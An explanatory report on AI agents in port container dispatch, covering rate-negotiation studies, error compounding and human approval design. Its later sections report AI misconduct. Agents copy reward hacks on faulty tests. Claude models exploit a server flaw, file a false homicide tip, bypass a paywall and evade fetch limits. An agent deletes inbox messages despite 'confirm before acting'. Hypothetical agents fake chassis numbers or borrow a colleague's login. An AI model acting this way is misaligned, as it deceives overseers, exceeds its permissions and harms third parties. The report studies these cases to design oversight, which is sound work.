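**Tying release to a verified party.** If the thief had tried to send another truck to the terminal before pickup, a pickup right assigned to the real haulier would have stopped that truck at the gate. This protection ends once the container leaves. Verisk warns that changing the address or contact after pickup can bypass controls that focus on choosing the carrier.

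The thief can also skip the agent and phone the driver with the new address. The driver therefore needs to follow the same rule as the software and keep the current destination until the change appears in the dispatch app.

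## Negotiating freight rates with AI agents

The carrier and the customer must agree on a price for a trip before the driver receives a destination. Cargo owners often leave this to a freight broker, a company that finds and hires carriers for them and keeps the difference between what the owner pays and what the carrier charges. A drayage company may negotiate as the carrier or, when it hires another haulier on a busy day, as the customer. The main experiments with AI agents used invented truck loads, second-hand goods and wholesale contracts, so their percentages may not apply to port containers.

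### Floor, target and ceiling

Suppose a broker needs a truck to take a container inland. Its pricing software supplies a floor of $1,800, where bidding starts; a target of $1,836, where the broker hopes to settle; and a ceiling of $2,400, above which the broker walks away. The carrier has a limit too, say $1,900, below which the trip loses money. Neither side knows the other's limit. Any price between $1,900 and $2,400 is better for both than no deal, so they are bargaining over how to divide that $500.

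AI agents have a limited number of rounds to negotiate a rate. A broker that raises its offers slowly pays less when it gets a truck, but gets one less often. The broker's target rate can also change during the negotiation. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, C.H. Robinson's finance chief describes seeking higher margins when volume is strong and pricing more aggressively when loads are scarce. Fuel prices matter too, and they can change quickly. Diesel futures rose 14% in one day in 2026, when ships stopped passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

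### Who chooses the number

The simplest design gives a language model the three figures and lets it bargain. Language models write persuasive messages, but several experiments have found that they bargain poorly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models mostly ignored how strong their position was, and conceded more when they held the advantage.

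Alternatively, a formula can set every price and the language model can put it into words. The formula gives the same price for the same inputs, costs almost nothing to run and leaves a record from which an auditor can recalculate the price. It also doesn't use the text of the carrier's message, so a manipulated email cannot make it offer a higher rate.

When C.H. Robinson quotes prices to cargo owners, an account team sets the pricing strategy and an AI agent creates the quote (C.H. Robinson, 2026). In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, the company's technology chief says the agent gets its figure from a separate pricing engine and had handled more than 1.5 million quotes. But quoting a price is easier than haggling with a carrier over ten rounds, and a formula for haggling has to work even when the target changes halfway through.

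### The anchor-and-resume rule

A method from April 2026 deals with that problem. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, start from a standard formula for the broker's offer in round *t* of at most *T* rounds:

offer(t) = floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor)

β = 3 / spread in percent

The spread is the gap between floor and target as a percentage of the floor. The offer rises quickly at first if β is above 1 and hardly moves until the last rounds if β is below 1. A narrow spread therefore makes the broker concede early, since it has little to gain by holding out, while a wide spread makes it hold firm. The constant 3 is the spread, in percent, at which the behaviour switches, and a broker can change it.

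With a target of $1,836, the spread is 2% and β is 1.5. After five of ten rounds, the broker has moved 63% of the way from $1,800 to its target and offers $1,822.68. If the pricing software then raises the target to $2,160, the spread becomes 20% and β falls to 0.15. In round 6 the broker moves only 3.3% of the way from $1,800 to the new target and offers $1,811.95, about $11 less than its previous offer, even though it is now willing to pay far more.

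The anchored rule first looks for the place on the new curve that matches the last offer. That offer was $22.68 above the floor, or 6.3% of the new $360 range, so

position = T × 0.063^β = 10 × 0.063^0.15 = 6.6.

The rule rounds this up to 7 and uses 7 in place of 6 in the formula, which gives an offer of $1,833.39. The rule then moves one position per round and stops at the target.

| Round | Plain formula | Anchored rule |
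|---|---|---|
| 5, before the change | $1,823 | $1,823 |
| 6 | $1,812 | $1,833 |
| 7 | $1,833 | $1,881 |
| 8 | $1,881 | $1,978 |
| 9 | $1,978 | $2,160 |
| 10 | $2,160 | $2,160 |

The rounding guarantees that the offer never falls, because the curve only rises and a position at or beyond the matching one cannot produce a lower price. This depends only on the last offer and the new curve, so it holds however often the target moves. If the target drops below what the broker has already offered, say to $1,820, the broker stays at $1,822.68. The proof assumes that the floor stays fixed, but a jump in fuel prices could easily raise the floor as well as the target.

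The guarantee matters because the carrier cannot see the pricing software. A dispatcher who is offered $1,823 and then $1,812 will probably suspect bad faith, and may have been about to accept the first offer. The carrier may end the negotiation, or be slower to answer the broker next time. But keeping an old offer has a drawback. The broker had to hold its price in 3.2% of the simulated negotiations that used the anchored rule, and only 29.7% of those ended in a deal, compared with 65.1% overall.

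### 115,125 simulated negotiations

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on synthetic loads, and the target changed once in each negotiation. In most tests, the carriers were scripts of five types. One conceded steadily, one copied the broker's concessions, one was a hardliner that barely moved and could walk away in round 8, one conceded only near the deadline, and one opened very high and came down slowly.

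| Experiment | What set the broker's price | Negotiations | Agreement | Savings | Withdrawn offers per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing rules against scripted carriers | Anchored rule | 21,000 | 65.1% | 69.0% | 0 |
| | Fixed slow curve, β = 0.6 | 21,000 | 66.0% | 72.2% | 0.07 |
| | Fixed straight line, β = 1 | 21,000 | 68.4% | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| | Fixed fast curve, β = 2 | 21,000 | 72.3% | 63.6% | 0.26 |
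| | Copying the carrier's concessions | 21,000 | 66.5% | 69.5% | 0 |
| Comparison with a language model | Anchored rule | 225 | 64.4% | 69.0% | 0 |
| | Language model | 2,250 | 69.6% | 64.2% | 2.64 |
| Carriers played by a language model | Anchored rule | 6,750 | 75.8% | 70.7% | 0 |

The comparison with a language model included another 900 negotiations with the other four rules. "Savings" means the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker keeps. On a load with a range of $1,800 to $2,400, savings of 69% mean a price of $1,986. In the synthetic loads, the target is halfway up the range, so a deal at the original target counts as 50% savings.

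The savings figures also exclude failed negotiations. If each failure counts as zero, the anchored rule has the lowest average of the five, at 44.9%, and the slow fixed curve has the highest, at 47.7%. Zero is a harsh value because a broker that loses one carrier may find another, but the ranking still weakens the claim that the anchored rule earns more. A better argument for the anchored rule is that it never withdraws an offer. Copying the carrier's concessions also avoided withdrawals, but it doesn't guarantee this and once came within four cents of withdrawing an offer.

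The rule adapted to the load as intended. When the ceiling was at most 4% above the floor, it reached agreement in 68.4% of cases, with savings of 61.7%. When the gap was more than 8%, agreement fell to 60.6% and savings rose to 76.4%. According to the paper's conclusion, 68.4% was the highest agreement rate of any strategy on loads with a narrow gap, but the fast fixed curve reached 72.3% regardless of the gap.

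The language model in the comparison was GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model that uses about 3.6 billion parameters at each step. It closed more deals than the anchored rule, though the difference was not statistically significant, and it saved less per deal. When failures are counted as zero, the two had almost the same average savings, at 44.7% and 44.4%. The model did much better with hardliners, closing 32.9% of those negotiations compared with 4.4% for the rule. It withdrew many offers, partly because the researchers deliberately didn't instruct it not to. A guardrail that blocks any offer below the previous one would have prevented this without a formula. A stronger model might also have saved more, so the experiment doesn't show how the formula compares with the best models of late 2026.

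When the same small model played the carriers, the agreement rate rose to 75.8%. Much of the increase came from carriers meant to be hardliners, which now made a deal 52.9% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes ignored its instructions to walk away. If so, the result is due as much to weak opponents as to the rule.

The research used no real freight data, and two of the three researchers work for Transportation Insight / NTG, whose brokerage business could use such a system. Real carriers would also notice that waiting gets them a better price. In the first experiment, carriers that waited for the deadline always got a deal, and the broker's savings were 66.6% with them, compared with 81.3% with cooperative carriers. On the $1,800 to $2,400 load, waiting would earn a carrier about $88 more. A carrier's agent that deals with the same broker every day could learn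 this quickly, and ten rounds of messages would cost it almost nothing.

### Nine models bargaining over a wholesale contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) is a larger test of language models as negotiators, though not in freight. Models play a seller and a buyer who must agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment within ten rounds. Each unit costs the seller $30 and retails for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. Both have instructions to refuse any contract that loses money. The study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

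In the 2,160 negotiations that made up the main part, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Efficiency is the share of the maximum joint profit that the two sides achieved.

| Model tier | Agreement | Average rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
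| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Game theory predicts that perfectly rational players would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. In the experiment, each extra round reduces both sides' profit. If profit is multiplied by 0.9 after each round, for example, a deal in round 3 is worth 81% of its face value. Liang and Xu treat this discount as a stress test, since a round between two agents takes seconds. For a container on its last free day, waiting for a person to approve the rate is more likely to cause a costly delay than the negotiation itself.

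The loss-making deals came almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), which lack the step-by-step reasoning of the other seven. In about four out of five cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. To avoid this, the buyer has to calculate its expected earnings when demand is uncertain. Checking a freight rate against a ceiling is far simpler, so the 19.2% probably overstates the risk for a broker. The result still shows that a model can break a limit that its instructions state plainly.

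Removing language made little difference to the negotiations. When the agents could exchange only numbers, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and efficiency from 95.4% to 92.8%. A booking form with a field for the price would therefore lose only a few deals.

### When one side has the stronger agent

In the same study, the choice of model affected how the buyer and seller split the joint profit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% when it sold to GPT-5.2. If a carrier's share of the $500 in the broker example fell by the same 17.1 percentage points, the carrier would earn about $85 less per load. On a load with only $36 to divide, it would earn about $6 less.

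This pattern does not hold across companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was nearly as efficient as the other flagships when it bargained with itself, but kept only 27.3% as a seller against them. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer. A carrier that buys the most capable model may still get poor rates, so Liang and Xu advise testing the particular pairing in simulation first. This is hard for a small trucking company, which seldom knows which model a broker uses or when the broker changes it.

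A strong opponent can also push a weak agent into a loss. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025 over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. OpenAI's o3 did best both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price enough to close the deal. When no profitable deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time.

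Conceding quickly did not help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share of the gains and the fewest deals.

The side whose AI agent gets a worse deal may never find out. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. For the same item, the stronger Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more than Haiku 4.5 and bought for $2.45 less, and the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet people rated both models' deals equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model in turn preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

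The participants were colleagues with $100 to spend, and a haulier who knows the going rate would be harder to fool. But a large broker's agent may handle thousands of loads a day, and a haulier would struggle to tell a small disadvantage on each load from a general dip in rates. Over time, the weaker side would be paid less for the same trips, even if nobody intended it.

Market data could narrow the gap. FreightWaves' *FleetWorks and SONAR partner to put live market intelligence* (2026), a press release, announces that agents that deal with carriers by phone, email and text message will have access to current market rates. Every carrier on the FleetWorks platform can use the feature, but brokers can use it only if they also subscribe to SONAR's data.

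### Price limits and human sign-off

A fixed price limit outside the language model prevents the worst outcome. The broker's system rejects any deal above $2,400, and the carrier's rejects any below $1,900, whatever the agents have written to each other. The limit has to apply to the whole price, including the chassis and waiting time if the carrier bills them separately. Each system also has to make sure the number it checks is the total. In four of Liang and Xu's contracts, GPT-4o-mini gave a price per unit where the total belonged, and a rate per mile could cause the same mistake in trucking. Bergemann and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by having agents make binding offers through a separate tool, so a price mentioned in a message was not binding.

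*How MIT students taught AI agents to trade*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a student-built marketplace that opens talks only if the two sides' requirements overlap. This would avoid the negotiations in which no price could suit both sides and GPT-4.1 sold at a loss. But both companies would have to trust the marketplace with their limits, and a broker has little reason to reveal the most it would pay to a platform that carriers also use.

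Limits don't determine how the $500 between them is divided. A carrier whose agent accepts $1,910 on every load stays within its limit but slowly falls behind carriers that negotiate better rates. The usual safeguard is human sign-off, which some vendors build in. In Numeo's *Let the AI Do the Talking*, the agent drafts an email to the broker at the dispatcher's target rate, and the dispatcher approves and sends it. In an early FleetWorks demonstration, reported in FreightCaviar's *Top Dedicated Carriers*, the agent talked a carrier down from $800 to $700 and left the final confirmation call to the broker's staff. Anthropic ran its market without sign-off but says real deployments should not work that way.

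Project Deal also suggests that reviewers won't catch poor deals if they see only the final price, since its participants could not tell good deals from poor ones. A dispatcher also needs to see the market rate for the route and the record of offers. Regularly comparing prices across many loads would show more than reviewing any single deal, because an $85 shortfall looks like ordinary variation unless it recurs every week.

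People are most useful where the price depends on something the agents did not discuss. In Overdrive's *Hey Bubba, why hasn't AI taken over trucking?*, a trucker asks what happens if a load weighs 20,000 pounds more than the broker claimed. A heavier container may need a different chassis, in which case the agreed rate was set for a different job. Nguyen and colleagues' formula handles only the rate, and they leave pickup times, waiting charges and payment terms to later work. A broker could reasonably let an agent close a standard load on its own at or below $1,836, and call in a person when the rate goes above the target or the carrier asks about anything else. Liang and Xu also recommend a limit on the number of rounds and a way to escalate stalled talks. On a container's last free day, these may matter more than saving another $20.

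## How errors spread across steps and companies

Agreeing a rate is only one step in moving a container, and a small chance of error at each step adds up over a whole job. An agent that handles an import container from the delivery order to the invoice completes about ten steps, or twelve if it also has to hire an outside haulier and chase a missing release.

### Twelve steps at 99%

If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps fail independently of one another, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. For twelve steps at 99%,

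0.99^12 = 0.886.

About 886 of 1,000 containers then go through without a mistake, and about 114 need correction. Only around six of those 114 involve more than one error.

| Reliability of each step | Jobs with no error | Repairs per 1,000 containers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54.0% | 460 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 114 |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 12 |

To get 99% of whole jobs right, each step could fail only about once in 1,200 attempts.

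The real figure can be better because checks catch errors. If a check after each step corrects 80% of the mistakes, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and only 24 containers in 1,000 need repair. But this assumes that the check and the step fail for different reasons. If every check relied on the agent's reading of the order, it would repeat the agent's mistakes, and 114 containers would again need repair.

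Errors with a common cause also arrive together. Suppose a terminal changes its lookup page on one day in every hundred, and on that day the agent misreads the availability of every container. The step is still 99% reliable on average, but a company with 40 containers a day would have 40 failures on that day and none on the other 99. A dispatcher who can repair five containers a day could keep up with the independent errors in the calculation, which come to between four and five a day, but not with 40 at once.

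The formula also treats each container as a separate job, but one mistake can spoil two jobs. This happens when an agent uses an order's second container number for the first delivery.

### Visible and silent failures

Some failures are visible, such as when the booking site rejects a request, a program crashes, or an expected reply doesn't arrive. Others are silent and leave records that look normal. PortAgent's three wrong plans, for example, ran without an error message. Silent failures usually do more damage because other companies act on the mistake before anyone finds it. A wrong container number, for instance, becomes harder to correct at each stage.

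| When someone notices | What has to change |
|---|---|
| Before booking | The draft order |
| After booking | The order and the terminal appointment |
| After dispatch | The order, the appointment, the driver's instructions and the truck's schedule |
| After the truck leaves the terminal | All of the above, plus a return trip for the wrong container, a new pickup for the right one and possibly demurrage |

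Silent failures also inflate a company's reliability figures. If 90 of the 114 failures are visible and 24 are silent, the company counts 910 jobs as successful and reports 91% reliability, when the true figure is 88.6%. To find the difference, someone has to compare a random sample of the apparently successful jobs with the original documents and the gate records. A sample of 100 would contain two or three silent failures on average, but has about a 6% chance of containing none.

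### Four agents in the Beer Game

When agents react to one another's decisions, small differences that aren't errors in themselves can also grow and become expensive. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* using the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s.

The game's four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player except the factory decides how many cases of beer to order from the next company up the chain, and the factory decides how many to produce. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the shipment takes another two weeks to arrive. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand, which starts at four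 cases a week and then rises to eight.

Many players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order it again. Their supplier mistakes the extra orders for real demand and orders even more. The swings in orders grow from one company to the next, which is called the bullwhip effect.

Long and colleagues gave each position to a language model. Every week the model received figures for its stock, backlog, incoming order, and latest order and delivery, and replied with a quantity to order. They compared the models with 12 teams from Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in all, and left out one team whose costs had reached $208,920.

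| Players | Average cost over 20 weeks | Compared with the student average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | 121% higher |
| Students, 11 teams | $3,207 | |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | 33% lower |
| GPT-5 mini with shared demand data and a spending limit | $1,596 | 50% lower |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | 77% lower |
| Small Qwen model with shared demand data and a spending limit | $652 | 80% lower |

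The paper attributes its main result, the 80% saving, to Qwen-3 4B in the text but lists the model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the detailed results. Both are small Alibaba models, and whichever one was used, the choice of model mattered far more than the extra data and the limit.

The student average is a weak benchmark because a few teams did very badly. The middle team of the eleven spent $1,735, and the best spent $696. The best AI configuration cost 62% less than the middle team, while GPT-5 mini without help cost 23% more. The best group of agents therefore played about as well as the best students, which is impressive for a small model with no special training.

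Costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, when all four agents could see current customer demand. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how demand fluctuated helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone.

### Why identical runs gave different results

To test reliability, Long and colleagues extended the game to 25 weeks and ran it 30 times with the same demand, instructions and model. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in its worst run. The small Qwen model averaged $1,585, with a worst run of $2,847. Student teams' costs in the 25-week game varied more, from $1,583 to $14,755 after the researchers excluded one extreme result. However, those teams were made up of different people, while the agents were copies of the same software in the same situation.

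The researchers call the growth of these differences "agent bullwhip". Let σ²(k,t) be the variance, across the repeated runs, of the order that company k places in week t. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows up the chain or over time:

σ²(k,t) > σ²(k−1,t) or σ²(k,t+1) > σ²(k,t).

Suppose that in week 10 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. Both average 8, but the wholesaler's orders are spread four times as widely, so their variance is 16 times as large. Agent bullwhip is how much orders in the same week can differ between games that started out identical, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect is the swing in orders from week to week within one game.

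Customer demand was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the differences. When the researchers held demand at four cases throughout the game, orders still varied, only slightly at the retailer but widely further up the chain.

A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows how this can happen. Each company forecasts demand from past orders, aims for a stock that covers θ weeks of it, and makes a random error with variance σ² in setting that target. If λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order, the variance of company k's orders across runs is at least

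2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γ^(k−1)), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The result is 2σ² for the retailer (company 1) and about 56σ² for the factory (company 4). The factory's orders therefore vary at least 28 times as much as the retailer's, although the two companies' own errors are equally large. Language models don't necessarily order by this rule, and the mathematical model unrealistically allows negative orders, so the factor of 28 illustrates the mechanism and is not a prediction for a real supply chain.

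### Why asking the model 100 times did not help

A common remedy for an inconsistent model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 answers is wrong about 1% of the time.

Long and colleagues took a vote among 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The results still varied widely from run to run, and extreme orders remained. Taking the median answer gave much the same outcome. The model lacked a sound ordering policy, so it repeated the same errors across answers, overreacting to backlogs and failing to account for beer already on its way. Any variation that remains after the vote passes to the next company, where it grows again.

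### How training and a spending limit reduced the worst costs

Two other methods worked much better on Qwen-3 4B. The first was further training. The researchers had the model play batches of simulated games with randomly generated demand, compared the costs, and adjusted the model to make the decisions from the cheaper games more likely. The same model played all four positions and learned from all of them. In the test, each copy again saw only its own company's information.

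The second was a guardrail that capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand. It required no training. When an agent ran out of stock and tried to place a huge order, the cap forced it to order less.

| Qwen-3 4B, 30 runs of 25 weeks | Average cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Spending limit | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
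| Further training across the chain | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

The spending limit cut the average cost of a run by 22% and the cost of the most expensive run by 45%. Training cut them by 40% and 52%. After training, even the most expensive run cost less than the untrained model's average. Using both the limit and training brought only a small further gain.

A spending limit has to fit the demand, which the researchers knew in advance. A limit that is too loose prevents nothing, and one that is too tight stops an agent from responding to a real increase in demand.

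When the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training. The successful version also scored each decision by the company's own later costs, so the main difference seems to be that it trained one model on the pooled experience of all four companies.

### What carries over to port dispatch

The 80% saving from the Beer Game does not apply to container dispatch. Players in the game decide how much to order, whereas a dispatcher mostly matches a particular container with a particular truck and time. Many of these decisions have a right answer that an agent can look up in the terminal's records. The players had no such records and nobody to phone, and no person could step in when an order looked absurd.

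The closest port equivalent is competition for something scarce. Suppose ten hauliers each need ten pickup slots and a terminal offers exactly 100. After a day when slots ran short, each haulier's agent requests 12 to be safe. With 120 requests for 100 slots, some agents get fewer than they need, and the next day they all request 15. The terminal now receives 150 requests when only 100 containers are waiting. A limit of one open appointment per container would stop this, just as the spending limit stopped panic orders. Pier 400 already has part of this protection, because it rejects import bookings for containers still on the ship.

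The testing method carries over better. A drayage company could run its agent on the same 500 past orders 30 times, with the outside systems simulated, and look at the worst run as well as the average. If the agent sends a container to the wrong place in two of the 30 runs, the average success rate will barely change.

Training across the whole chain would be much harder to copy than a fixed limit, which requires no shared records or retraining. To train this way, the shipping line, the terminal and the haulier would have to pool records that they now keep from one another, and many companies use models that they cannot retrain.

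### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in the Beer Game made poor decisions while following the rules, but agents that share a work log can also learn from one another to break rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

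Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit the tests and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore act honestly by failing the test or reporting it, or dishonestly by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, each agent saw its teammates' earlier code in a shared file, where an automatic check had marked it "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

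In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in a team with an empty file and without the sentence.

Catching a cheat only partly prevented other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file copied it. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The rejected code still contained a way to pass the test, which may be why so many agents used it.

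Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the file had already marked it as accepted. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the file, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written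 notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that the same supplier's other models are safe. *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems* (2026), which Vaid cites, found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

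All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The faulty test also made it impossible for honest agents to succeed, which is rarer in office work. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast for freight, but the same conditions could easily occur there.

In a hypothetical port case, a terminal's booking form requires a chassis number, and a haulier's agent doesn't have one yet. It enters a made-up number that fits the format, and the site confirms the slot. The shared log records a success, so the haulier's other agents start entering made-up numbers too. Nobody notices until the gate turns away several trucks one morning. The 99% calculation would not account for this, because the agents' errors are no longer independent.

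Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. In the port case, the haulier could mark a booking as successful only when the terminal's gate record shows that the truck left with the right container. Deleting the bad entry from the log might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

### Unintended actions on outside websites

Agents can also break rules without an example to copy, sometimes on other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to escape limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal,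 state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up account of seeing someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was dated 18 July, and Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The failure was silent because the website accepted the form and the test continued.

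In another case, Claude requested a token that let it query a dashboard of vote counts from the state of Georgia, whose data normally costs money. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that no person had authorised this, and that Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

These cases show that such actions happen, but not how often. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of past transcripts that began in July. It has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A drayage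 company can't keep its agent offline for long, because the agent needs the websites of terminals and shipping lines to do its job.

Even a very low rate of unauthorised actions would matter when an agent handles many containers. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something unauthorised once in 100,000 page visits. If it handles 1,000 containers a day and visits 20 pages for each, it makes 20,000 visits a day, and the company should expect an incident about every five days.

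A hypothetical port dispatch agent that has reached a terminal's limit on container lookups could log in with a second employee's account to finish the morning's list. The dispatcher would see only the completed list, which might look like good service. If the terminal then blocked the company for misusing its site, the company could no longer book slots for any of its trucks, including those whose jobs the agent had handled correctly.

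The police form also shows why a list of forbidden actions is weak protection, because the agent did something nobody had thought to forbid. A company can instead list what the agent may do, such as reading the lookup page and submitting the appointment form under its own account, and have a guardrail block everything else. The guardrail has to check where a link finally leads, not only the address the agent requests, because a shortened link could take the agent to a site outside the list.

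## Deciding which actions people approve and monitor

A guardrail that limits an agent to a list of permitted actions doesn't stop it from carrying out those actions badly, such as by booking the wrong slot. For each action on the list, the company has to decide whether a person approves it beforehand, monitors it and can step in, or checks a sample of results later. People can't approve every action because, at 1,000 containers a day with twelve steps each and 30 seconds per approval, the approvals would take 100 hours a day.

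### Sorting actions by the damage an error can do

How closely people oversee an action depends on whether the company can undo it, how much harm an error would do and who would suffer it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a similar scale for agents that operate ordinary software. Logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. In port dispatch, this gives roughly the following order.

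| Action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of an error | Who bears it | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status query | Nothing to undo | Small, unless a later step relies on a misread status | The company | Log it and check samples |
| Appointment | Yes, while other slots remain | A wasted trip, perhaps a day's demurrage | Driver, cargo owner | Automatic within fixed rules, with monitoring |
| Rate commitment | Rarely, once the other side accepts | The overpayment, or a dispute | Both companies | Automatic up to the target rate, approval above it |
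| Customs entry | It can file a correction, but the delay remains | A hold, penalties, demurrage | Importer, broker | Approval by the customs broker |
| Dangerous-goods instruction | Not after an accident | Injury, fire | Drivers, terminal workers, the public | Approval by a qualified person, every time |
| Container release | Only until the truck leaves | Up to the whole cargo | Cargo owner, shipping line | Approval, at least for any new haulier |

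The same action can move up or down this list. A missed slot, for example, costs more on the last free day, when it can add $300 in demurrage. A company that counts only its own losses will review too little, because some mistakes, such as releasing a container to the wrong haulier, mostly hurt the cargo owner.

A company can sometimes make an action safer by splitting it into steps. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends drafts, dry runs and staged execution where possible. If an agent prepares a customs entry for a broker to file, the agent does most of the typing, and its mistakes are still easy to correct before the broker files it.

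### Approval, monitoring and later checks

Of the three methods, only approval before the action can prevent all of the damage, but it delays every job, including the correct ones. The software that carries out the action also has to enforce the approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

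*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how two commercial products handle approval. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve or reject an action, or hand over control so the person can change the details. A dispatcher would often prefer to change the details. If the agent has chosen the right terminal but the wrong hour, correcting the hour is faster than rejecting the booking and waiting for another proposal.

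Monitoring works only when the action lasts longer than a person needs to notice and react. An operator can stop a crane halfway through a move, but an agent submits an appointment form in a second. The company can give people time to intervene by holding each driver's order for, say, ten minutes before the system sends it.

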